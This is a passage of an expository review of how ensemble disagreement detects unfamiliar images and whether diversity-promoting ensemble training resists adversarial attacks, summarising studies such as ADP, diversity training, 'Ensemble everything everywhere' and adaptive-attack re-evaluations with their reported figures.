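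The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement did best. Its images were chosen because a trained ResNet classified them confidently and wrongly. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually more confident about these images and so could disagree more.

### Why an ensemble can help anyway

The ensemble's average entropy still detected unfamiliar images better than the entropy of one network. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a detector that flags an image as unfamiliar if its entropy score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 bits and five networks give an unfamiliar image entropies of 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The first network alone would miss the image, but the average of 3 would flag it. The networks miss different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes, as averaging predictions does in bagging.

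On this account, diversity still matters, but the members need to differ in their detection errors. Their disagreement about the label needn't indicate whether the image is unfamiliar. The account also implies that averaging a better score should give a better detector, and average energy was the best score in the comparison. But a single network's energy beat every entropy-based score of the ensemble, so someone who can run only one network gains more by switching to energy than they would by adding four networks and keeping an entropy-based score.

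### Where disagreement does better

Disagreement has outperformed other scores in some newer comparisons. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained a five-member ensemble on the records of intensive-care patients and then gave it records of newborns. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.752 for telling the two groups apart, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the highest predicted probability. The experiment used only one trained ensemble, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

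*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) used the spread of an ensemble's predictions to decide which corrupted images to reject, and used a single network to classify images. At strict thresholds, the spread worked better than confidence scores across different kinds and degrees of corruption. This is a fairer test of disagreement than most, because the ensemble couldn't improve the results by classifying more accurately.

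Other results show that disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, but not that it is the best detector. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the mutual information of a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 3.2 times as high on images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes, as on CIFAR-100 images. An ensemble that needs fewer resources had a ratio of 3.4. But the two groups can still overlap a lot when the ratio of their averages is large. In the hospital test, a score based on variance had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.7 against 2.3) but a slightly lower AUROC.

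Ensembles designed to use fewer resources also need checking before anyone relies on their disagreement. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a popular design whose members share most of their weights and found that, judging by its disagreement, it looked more like a single network than a true ensemble.

### Larger and more diverse members

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement between ensemble members tends to vanish as the members get larger. The effect is clearest when each member is itself an ensemble. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's average prediction as one member. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement was worse at detecting those photographs. We should expect this, since averages over large groups all approach the same value.

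A single wide network may do something similar internally if it averages over many parts that could make their own predictions. In Kirsch's tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, but their disagreement became slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing. This was possible because disagreement also shrank on ordinary digits, and detection depends on the ranking of inputs, not on the size of the scores. A threshold chosen for small networks would therefore be too high for large ones, even if disagreement were just as good a warning.

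Large networks that disagree too little can be trained to disagree more, but this can make their joint predictions worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions. Rewarding diversity improved ensembles of small networks, as it does for trees. It harmed ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet-18, because the members lost more accuracy than the ensemble gained from their diversity. Penalising diversity usually did not harm ensembles of large networks and sometimes improved them.

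Large networks are confident and right about most inputs, so their predictions usually can't become more diverse unless at least one network gets worse. Suppose two members of an ensemble both give the correct label a probability of 99%. If one drops to 79%, the average falls to 89%, and the cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.12. When both members give the correct label 50%, one can move to 70% and the other to 30% without changing the average. Inputs with such uncertain predictions are common for small networks and rare for large ones.

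Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing different designs gave slightly better predictions than repeating one design, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though they usually differed less from one another. These results suggest that making members disagree everywhere to get a warning may reduce the classifier's accuracy. The study measured the quality of predictions, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't show whether forced diversity makes disagreement a worse warning.

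### Confidence far from the data

There is also a theoretical reason why disagreement can fail far from the training data. The basic units of a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input. A straight line away from the data eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the differences between the raw outputs grow at a constant rate.

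Suppose a spam filter uses the length of the longest run of capital letters as a feature, and in the outer region the log-odds of spam equal 0.1 times that length. A run of 20 capitals gives a spam probability of 88%, and a run of 100 gives 99.995%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that as an input is scaled up in almost any direction, the probability of some label approaches 100%. The exception is when two labels have exactly the same slopes in the outer region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

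Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to ensembles. They proved that if every member's outputs respond to every feature in its outer region, the ensemble's uncertainty approaches a fixed value as a single feature increases without limit, whether uncertainty is measured by total entropy, variance or mutual information.

The fixed value depends on which label each member favours in the limit. A second network whose log-odds of spam equal 0.05 times the length of the run gives a spam probability of 73% at 20 capitals and 99.3% at 100, so the two networks agree more and more as the email gets stranger. If five members all favour spam in the limit, their mutual information falls to zero. If four favour spam and one doesn't, it approaches 0.72 bits, the vote entropy of a four-to-one split. The ensemble then behaves like a group of fully grown trees that output only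 0% or 100%. The score doesn't keep rising with distance in either case, so it can't be used to distinguish a very strange email from a moderately strange one.

Confident disagreement probably explains the neural networks' results on Haas and Hüllermeier's breast cancer data, but the theorem also allows confident agreement and doesn't establish which is more common. Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the problem with data shaped like two half-moons. An ordinary ensemble had large areas of constant uncertainty extending away from the data, while an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members had fewer.

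Some models are designed not to grow more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Networks that predict from an input's distance to stored examples return to nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain keeps confidence below a limit that is itself under 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this limit can still be well above even odds.

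It is also unclear in theory what disagreement measures. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies simplified models with more parameters than they need to fit the training data. The variance among the predictions of an ensemble of these models measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger. This matches a standard notion of uncertainty only under special assumptions.

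### Features that no member has learned

The theorems about distance don't directly apply to images, because a pixel's brightness has a maximum. But an unfamiliar image can still get a confident prediction if the network's features for it resemble those of a familiar class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network hadn't been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on the distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

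Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among the known labels, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A classifier trained on cats but not dogs may be unsure about a blurred cat, yet confidently label a dog as a cat. The researchers conclude that ensembles don't solve this problem. Five networks that learn to separate the same three classes may well all learn features that make a dog look like a cat, even from different random starting weights. In the malware tests, a shared feature extractor caused the same kind of failure.

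This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee, but such detectors can still be useful. The ImageNet scores above were far better than guessing on most collections. How well the detectors work depends on whether the features learned for the known classes happen to separate the unfamiliar ones too.

### Training members to differ elsewhere

If ordinary training doesn't make members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, a developer can ask for it directly. Agree to Disagree, a method from 2023, trains members to give the correct labels on the training data and to differ on a second, unlabelled set of unusual inputs. Let p and q be the probabilities that two members give to the label the first one prefers. The loss for each unusual input is

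−log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)).

The loss falls when the two members disagree, from 1.71 if both give a class a 90% probability to 0.20 if one gives it 90% and the other 10%. Unlike the diversity rewards that hurt large networks, this loss is not applied to the ordinary training examples.

The method needs a suitable set of unusual inputs and compares every pair of members, which takes much more computation as the ensemble grows. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) removes both requirements. Its method encourages disagreement on the training examples that are hardest for the ensemble, and compares only one random pair of members at a time. The five members also share a large pretrained network and differ only in its last two layers, which saves more computation.

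Their disagreement score takes the highest probability any member gives to each label and sums these over all labels. (They also divide by the number of labels, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The sum is 1 if all five members are certain of the same label, and 3 if each is certain of one label but they choose three different labels between them. The table shows the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from ordinary ImageNet images. "Confidence" means the highest probability in the prediction, averaged over members where there are several.

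| Model and score | iNaturalist | OpenImages | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 0.958 | 0.909 | 0.615 | 0.833 |
| Plain ensemble, disagreement | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| Ensemble with varied training settings, confidence | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.642 | 0.861 |
| Diversified ensemble, disagreement | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.681 | 0.894 |

Training for disagreement turned the worst detector into the best. However, the plain ensemble was a weak baseline because its members shared all but two layers and gave almost identical answers. The members of a full deep ensemble would probably have disagreed more usefully. On iNaturalist and OpenImages, the ensemble trained for disagreement has only a small lead over the method in the third row, which needed no special loss.

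The diversified ensemble was also less accurate as a classifier. The version in the first two columns labelled 82.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 85.4% for a single network, and the version in the last two columns labelled only 1.0% correctly. The five members of that second version typically gave five different labels even to ordinary images, so it could only flag suspicious inputs while a separate classifier did the labelling. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose each version for its performance on the same kind of unfamiliar image it was tested on, which a user can't do for inputs nobody has seen yet.

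The original Agree to Disagree used artistic and cartoon versions of ImageNet objects as its unusual inputs. It had an AUROC of 0.971 on iNaturalist and kept an accuracy of 85.2%. When such a set is available, the original method seems to give nearly the same benefit while reducing the classifier's accuracy much less.

### Satellite images

In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) made unusual inputs by blurring training images. They worked with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Five ordinary networks disagreed about 12 times as much on heavily blurred images as on clear ones, which suggested that blurred images would be good inputs on which to encourage disagreement.

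Each of their ensembles has up to three trained networks, and each network has five small output layers, or heads, that share its features. The heads learn to classify clear images correctly and to give different predictions for blurred ones. With ordinary training, the heads tend to make nearly the same predictions because they receive identical features and labels.

Anumasa and colleagues trained models on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use, and tested them on other collections of aerial images. They reported confidence and disagreement for the same models, so the two scores can be compared directly. The table shows their results for one type of network on the UCM collection. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false alarm rate.

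| Ensemble | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, disagreement | Missed, confidence (%) | Missed, disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.948 | 0.952 | 23.7 | 22.4 |
| Three networks with five heads, ordinary training | 0.951 | 0.933 | 22.3 | 33.8 |
| Three networks with five heads, agree–disagree training | 0.971 | 0.960 | 14.8 | 25.8 |

Agree–disagree training improved both scores, and accuracy on EuroSAT stayed at 98.3%, within 0.2 points of the five separate networks. The system also needed 38% fewer parameters. The confidence of the average prediction was the best detector and missed far fewer images than disagreement did. Training the heads to differ apparently helped mostly by making their average less confident about strange images. With five separate networks, however, disagreement did slightly better, and with a second type of network the two scores were nearly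 equal.

The advantage was less reliable for unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes. On one such collection, disagreement in the new ensemble had a higher AUROC than disagreement among five separate networks (0.925 against 0.905), but it missed slightly more of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate (36.9% against 35.2%). With the second type of network, the new ensemble missed 39.5% and the separate networks missed 31.2%. Blurring trains the heads to differ when fine detail is missing, but a sharp picture of a similar landscape still has that detail.

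## Can training for disagreement stop an attacker who knows the defence?

Training members to disagree on blurred or unusual images made some ensembles better at flagging unfamiliar images. Adversarial examples are harder to flag because they closely resemble ordinary images and the attacker has searched for a weakness. Researchers have tried several ways to stop one alteration from fooling every member. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' tests but much worse when other people attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked.

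### Why one altered image fools several networks

An attacker who has a copy of a network usually starts from the gradient of its loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Small changes to the image in the direction of the gradient make an error more likely. Most tests limit how much any pixel value may change, often to 3% of its range, a change that a person can hardly see.

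An ensemble can outvote a fooled network if the altered image doesn't fool the others. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tested whether images altered to fool one ensemble also fool another. They trained an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks (small image classifiers) on CIFAR-10, and it labelled 88.9% of ordinary test images correctly. They then trained a second ensemble of the same design on the same data and altered images to fool that one. Changes of at most 3% cut the first ensemble's accuracy to 8.6%. An ensemble of mixed designs did little better, at 10.6%, when the attacker's ensemble had the same mix.

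One explanation of this transferability is geometrical. A small change to an image can fool a given network in many different directions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so these directions can span a region with many dimensions, and the regions for two networks are likely to overlap. A change in the overlap fools both networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this by training an ensemble to have less overlap. They found fewer independent directions that fooled it, and fewer transferred attacks succeeded. This supports the explanation, although the training also made the ensemble less accurate on ordinary images.

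Another explanation is that networks trained on the same images learn many of the same features. Some of these features are non-robust, meaning that they help predict the label but tiny changes to the image can reverse them. Reversing such a feature misleads every network that relies on it. One of the training methods reviewed in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) therefore tries to make the members' non-robust features differ. The two explanations are compatible, since shared features would make the regions overlap.

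Networks that misclassify the same input tend to choose the same wrong label. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) report in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* that networks mostly mistake altered images of one class for a few particular other classes, and that different networks tend to make the same mistakes. An attack that transfers between networks therefore threatens both the ensemble's accuracy and a warning based on disagreement.

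### Rewarding disagreement on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks to label ordinary images correctly and to disagree about copies of them with random noise added. For each training image, the loss is

average cross-entropy on the clean image + λ × average agreement on the noisy copy,

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The agreement of two members is the sum, over all labels, of the product of their probabilities. If both give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If one of them reverses the two figures, it falls to 0.18.

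The ensemble uses ranks to decide which images to reject. Each member gives 0 to its first-choice label, 1 to its second, and so on. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each label and takes the lowest total as the disagreement score. If three members put "cat" first and two put it third, the total for "cat" is 4. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble rejects an image if its score is above 5. At this threshold, the false alarm rate was 4.6% on clean images, but the ensemble also rejected 39.2% of images with mild, harmless noise.

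The table shows four of the tests on CIFAR-10. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of altered images that the ensemble accepted and mislabelled.

| Attack | Rejected (%) | Accepted and wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C&W, by an attacker who has the ensemble | 68.1 | 30 |
| C&W, by an attacker unaware of the defence | 6.4 | 47 |
| Basic iterative, seeking errors | 48.8 | 50 |
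| Basic iterative, seeking errors and agreement | 27.1 | 49 |

In the first two rows, the attacker who has the ensemble does worse than the one who is unaware of it. Extra knowledge can't make the best attack weaker, because the informed attacker could always use the unaware attacker's images, so the first test must have underestimated what an informed attacker could do. The second row is also discouraging, because the members mostly agreed about images that weren't designed to make them agree. A likely reason is that random noise seldom points in the directions that attackers use, so members can learn to differ on noise without differing on adversarial examples.

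The attack in the last row was designed to increase the members' agreement as well as their errors. The ensemble rejected fewer of these images but labelled more of them correctly, so about half got through with or without the added aim. Bagnall and colleagues tested this combined aim only with the basic iterative attack and a simpler one-step attack, not with C&W, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger search would achieve.

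### Specialists whose conflict limits confidence

In 2017, Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné proposed training ensemble members on different sets of classes. For each class, they listed the classes that attacks most often turn it into. One specialist learns only the classes on that list, and another learns only the rest. With ten classes, there are 20 specialists, plus a generalist that learns all ten. The generalist and one specialist from each pair learn any given class, so 11 of the 21 members cover it.

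In the 2020 version, the ensemble checks whether any class gets the votes of all 11 members trained on it. If one does, the ensemble averages the predictions of those 11. Otherwise, it averages the predictions of all 21 members. In that case, each label has at most 10 votes, and the members that vote for a different label usually give it almost no probability, so its average probability is at most about 10/21, or 0.48. (Abbasi and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit of 0.5 + 1/(2M) for M members, which is 0.52 here.) A fixed threshold of 0.5 should therefore reject nearly all inputs on which the specialists conflict.

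This limit doesn't apply when the 11 members agree on a wrong label. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked the original version by searching for such agreement. They chose a random wrong label for each of up to 100 handwritten digits. For every digit, they found an alteration that made all the members trained to recognise the wrong label vote for it, so the ensemble gave its wrong answers with the highest possible confidence. The changes had to be 81% larger than for a single network. Spread evenly, they would alter each pixel by about 9% of its range instead of 5%.

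Abbasi and colleagues responded by testing attackers with several levels of access to the ensemble. When the attacker had the whole ensemble, a ten-step attack produced confident errors on 13.6% of digits, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 34.2% and 45.8%. But they tested the stronger method that He and colleagues had used only with attackers who didn't have the ensemble itself. One of these attackers knew how the defence worked and practised on another specialist ensemble. The defence rejected 74 of that attacker's 100 digits, and some of the other 26 were distorted enough to mislead a person.

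The ensemble of specialists also did worse than a single network on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it rejected a correct answer or accepted a wrong one for 21.3% of images, compared with 12.1% for the single network.

### Spreading the wrong answers

Training accurate networks to disagree can make them less accurate, as the experiments on forced diversity showed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this by encouraging networks to differ only in how they divide probability among the wrong labels. Suppose three networks each give a picture of a dog a 70% chance of being a dog. One could divide the other 30% among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. An alteration that pushes the first network towards "ship" should then be less likely to push the others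 the same way.

Their method, ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), minimises

sum of the members' cross-entropies − α × entropy of the average prediction − β × log D.

Each member's probabilities for the wrong labels form a vector, which is scaled to length 1. D is the square of the volume that these vectors span. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both members divide their wrong-label probability in the same proportions and 1 if they put it on entirely different labels. Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary, because without it the ideal solution gives the correct label 100% and leaves no probability to spread over the wrong ones.

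Three networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10 misclassified 6.6% of ordinary images, slightly fewer than the 6.8% for an ordinary ensemble. When an attacker with full access could change each pixel by 1%, they classified 48.4% of images correctly, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble. Pang and colleagues also suggested using the diversity of the wrong-label predictions as a score to detect altered images.

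In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the 48.4% accuracy to zero under the same 1% limit. They were suspicious because ADP seemed to resist attacks better than adversarial training, in which networks learn from altered images, and because the original attacks had stopped after only ten steps. A longer search with larger steps lowered the accuracy to 10%, and repeated attempts and a second kind of attack lowered it to zero. They tried only to change the ensemble's labels and didn't test the detection score.

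They also re-examined EMPIR and the error-correcting-code ensemble. EMPIR combines networks that store numbers with different precision. In the error-correcting-code ensemble, each member makes different yes-or-no predictions about the class, and the ensemble picks the class whose list of correct answers best matches those predictions.

| Ensemble | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
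|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48% (1% change) | 0% (1% change) |
| EMPIR | 13.5% (10% change) | 1.5% (3% change) |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% (3% change) | under 5% (3% change) |

These were three of 13 published defences in the study, and all 13 did worse than their inventors had reported. Nearly all the inventors had already tried some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests usually failed because the inventors applied familiar methods poorly, so breaking the defences needed no new techniques.

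They leave as an exercise the question of whether the error-correcting-code ensemble would be more robust if it refused to answer unless every member's answer matched the code for one class. This rule would certainly reject more ordinary images. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, instead changed the design of the networks and promoted diversity among them. The resulting ensemble resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did, and adversarial training improved it further.

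### Pointing the gradients in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, diversity training, works on the gradients themselves. If two members' gradients point the same way, a change that raises one member's loss also raises the other's. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 in that case, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The training loss is

average cross-entropy + λ × log(sum over all pairs of members of exp(cosine)).

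The second term is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, so reducing it mainly separates the gradients that are most alike.

The method was tested against an attacker who knows the training data and the design of the networks but not their weights, and who therefore practises on a substitute ensemble. The table gives the accuracy of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of five attacks. Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier method, adds images altered to fool a separate, fixed network to the training data.

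| Training | Ordinary images (%) | 3% change (%) | 9% change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Diversity training | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

Diversity training made transferred attacks much less successful but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about five points. Ensemble adversarial training alone did better than diversity training alone on all three measures, but combining the two gave the strongest resistance to attacks.

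Kariyappa and Qureshi made no claim about attackers who have the ensemble. Guo, Qian and colleagues later tested this method against an attacker with full access in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (2025). The attacker reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, again with changes of at most 3%.

Simple geometry suggests why different gradients don't stop an attacker who knows the defence. Suppose five members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and each member's loss changes linearly with the image. Moving the image along the average of the five gradients raises every member's loss about 0.45 (1/√5) times as fast as moving it along that member's own gradient. The attacker therefore needs a change about 2.2 times as large to fool all five members as to fool one, or about 1.7 times as large to fool three and win the vote.

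Opposite gradients would be a better defence, but five gradients can't all oppose one another. At least one pair will always have a cosine of −0.25 or more. Real networks don't have linear losses, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much harder the attack becomes.

### Searching for agreement as well as error

The ensemble calculates its label and its disagreement score from the same outputs. An attacker who can run the whole ensemble can therefore search for an input with both a wrong label and a low score. Diversity may make such inputs rarer, or push them further from the original image, but the attacker needs only one within the permitted changes. The Android malware ensembles failed in the same way when all ten members accepted disguised apps.

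Warren He and colleagues demonstrated this on feature squeezing, a defence that compares a network's predictions for an original image, a copy with fewer colours and a slightly smoothed copy. The system flags the image if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. Its inventors reported that it distinguished altered handwritten digits from ordinary ones with 99.7% accuracy when the attacker ignored the defence.

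He and colleagues designed their attack with the defence in mind, and it succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average disagreement was 0.168 for the altered images and 0.225 for the originals, so the altered images appeared less suspicious on average. The same happened with the largest changes to the speech data in the tests on tree ensembles.

Combining unrelated detectors didn't help much either. He and colleagues combined three detectors developed by different teams and flagged an image if any of them did. The attacker needed a change about 60% larger than for an undefended network, but it was still too small to see. Alterations made to evade one of the detectors also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair, so attacks can transfer between detectors as well as between classifiers.

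Averaging can even help a strong attack. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network that adds random noise to its own calculations, so each run acts as a different ensemble member. Combining 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using one against weak attacks, but less accurate against strong ones. The paper suggests that most runs were wrong under strong attacks, so the combined answer was reliably wrong while a single run was sometimes right by luck. The same happens when members make independent errors and are each wrong more than half the time.

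Diversity is more useful against attackers who lack the ensemble's weights. They have to design their alterations on a substitute model, and these succeed only if they also fool enough members of the real ensemble, usually in the same way. Diversity training raised accuracy against such attackers from 8.6% to 50.0%, and the specialists rejected 74% of the digits they altered. In both tests the attackers knew how the defence was built or trained their substitute on the same data, so attackers who knew less would probably have done worse.

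Larger ensembles can also make some attacks harder, even when the attacker has full access to the ensemble. *Multi-attacks* (2023) looked for a single pattern of changes that would fool an ensemble on many images at once. As the ensemble grew from one network towards ten, the same amount of searching produced patterns that worked on fewer images. A larger ensemble still doesn't protect any particular image from a change made for that image alone.

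### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) revived hopes that an ensemble could resist informed attackers without adversarial training. Its defence builds the ensemble inside a single network. The network receives four copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and other small changes. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and the defence combines these predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog.

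An ordinary average would make poor use of this disagreement, because one member with extreme scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose two classifiers each give "dog" a raw score of 2 and "car" a score of 0, while a third gives "dog" 0 and "car" 10. The averages are 1.3 for "dog" and 3.3 for "car", so "car" wins although two of the three classifiers prefer "dog".

The defence uses a rule called CrossMax instead. It first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, which gives 0 and −2, 0 and −2, and −10 and 0. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each label, which is already 0 for both labels here. Finally it takes the median for each label, and "dog" wins by 0 to −2. (For the layers of one network, the defence takes a score near the top, such as the third highest, instead of the median.)

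Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with image changes of up to 3%. These accuracies were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained models. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), researchers favour it because its settings are fixed, its attacks are varied and it checks that each search has run long enough.

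Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) disputed the result in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. In their first version, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025) found a bug in that attack, described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round relative to the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction, replaced their results and added those of a second team.

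| Test of the public version | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Corrected adaptive attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The corrected figures come from 100 images per data set, so they could be off by several points, but the drop is much larger than that. AutoAttack had failed because the defence's randomness and the CrossMax rule made the gradient a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a network modified so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of images.

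Fort measured an accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 when the attack kept to the limit, and considers that meaningful protection. This was a preliminary result for a stronger model, which combined all 54 layers of its network, so it doesn't contradict the 13.6%. Fort also argues that some of the attacks counted as successful changed what the picture shows. At a lecture, the audience saw two altered images with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the network's wrong answers ("road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea). Two images are little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the alterations looked like anything recognisable.

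Both sides agree that the first attack broke the rules and that the defence is weaker than it had appeared under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake.

### How diversity lowers the loss under attack

Guo and colleagues worked out how diversity affects an ensemble's loss when an attacker can alter the input. Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition covers only the unaltered input, and an attacker may alter the input differently when targeting a single member than when targeting the whole ensemble. Guo and colleagues proved that calculating the exact gain from combining even two ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore used an approximation that assumes each prediction changes linearly with the input.

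Let e be a model's error on the original input and G the length of its gradient, here the gradient of the prediction. An attacker who can move the input by a distance s can increase the size of the error by at most sG. The worst squared error is therefore

(|e| + sG)² = e² + 2s|e|G + s²G².

This applies to each member and also to the ensemble, whose error and gradient are the averages of the members'. Subtracting one from the other gives

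ensemble's worst loss = members' average worst loss − prediction diversity − 2s × cross diversity − s² × gradient diversity.

The three kinds of diversity measure how much averaging reduces e², |e|G and G² respectively. Prediction diversity is the ordinary ambiguity. If two members have errors of 1 and 3 and perpendicular gradients, each of length 2, the ensemble has an error of 2 and a gradient of length 1.41.

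| | e² | \|e\|G | G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Average of the members | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Diversity (the difference) | 1 | 1.17 | 2 |

If s = 0.5, the members' worst losses are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble's worst loss is 10 − 1 − 1.17 − 0.5 = 7.33. If the two gradients pointed the same way, only the prediction diversity of 1 would be subtracted, and the loss would be 9. Different gradients therefore reduce the worst loss, but it is still well above the ensemble's loss of 4 on the unaltered input.

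The last two terms grow with s, so a measure of diversity based only on predictions for clean inputs becomes less informative as the attacker's freedom increases. The formula also depends on the lengths of the gradients and the members' errors, which methods that use only the angles between gradients ignore. Guo and colleagues give an example of two ensembles that have the same average cosine and the same average member loss under attack, but worst losses of 8 and about 7.2. A similar formula holds for cross-entropy with two labels.

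### AdvEOAP and what diversity adds to adversarial training

Guo and colleagues used this analysis to design AdvEOAP (adversarial ensemble training with orthogonal adversarial predictions). It trains each member on images altered to fool that member. It also applies Pang and colleagues' idea to the altered images instead of the clean ones, so that members which an attack misleads should at least choose different wrong labels. For each training image, the loss is

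sum of the members' losses on their altered images − λ × (entropy + α × log D),

where the entropy and D now describe predictions for the altered images.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with full access. The attack could change inputs by up to 20% for the handwritten digits and 3% for CIFAR-10. The ensembles had three members for the digits and eight for CIFAR-10.

| Method | What it does | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
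|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEOAP | adversarial training, spreads wrong labels on altered images | 94.1 | 47.9 |
| AdvADP | adversarial training, spreads wrong labels on clean images | 92.9 | 42.2 |
| TRS | misaligns gradients and makes members smoother | 78.6 | 32.6 |
| DVERGE | trains members on one another's altered images | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Diversity training | misaligns gradients | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADP | spreads wrong labels on clean images | 0.0 | 0.0 |

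ADP and AdvADP use the same measure of diversity, but only AdvADP, which adds adversarial training, keeps any accuracy under attack. Guo and colleagues also trained AdvEOAP without its diversity term and tested both versions with one of AutoAttack's components. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.8% without the term and 52.0% with it. Almost all of the protection therefore came from adversarial training. Even without the term, AdvEOAP did better than AdvADP, which scored 44.2% in the same test, so much of the gap between the two methods must come from something other than diversity.

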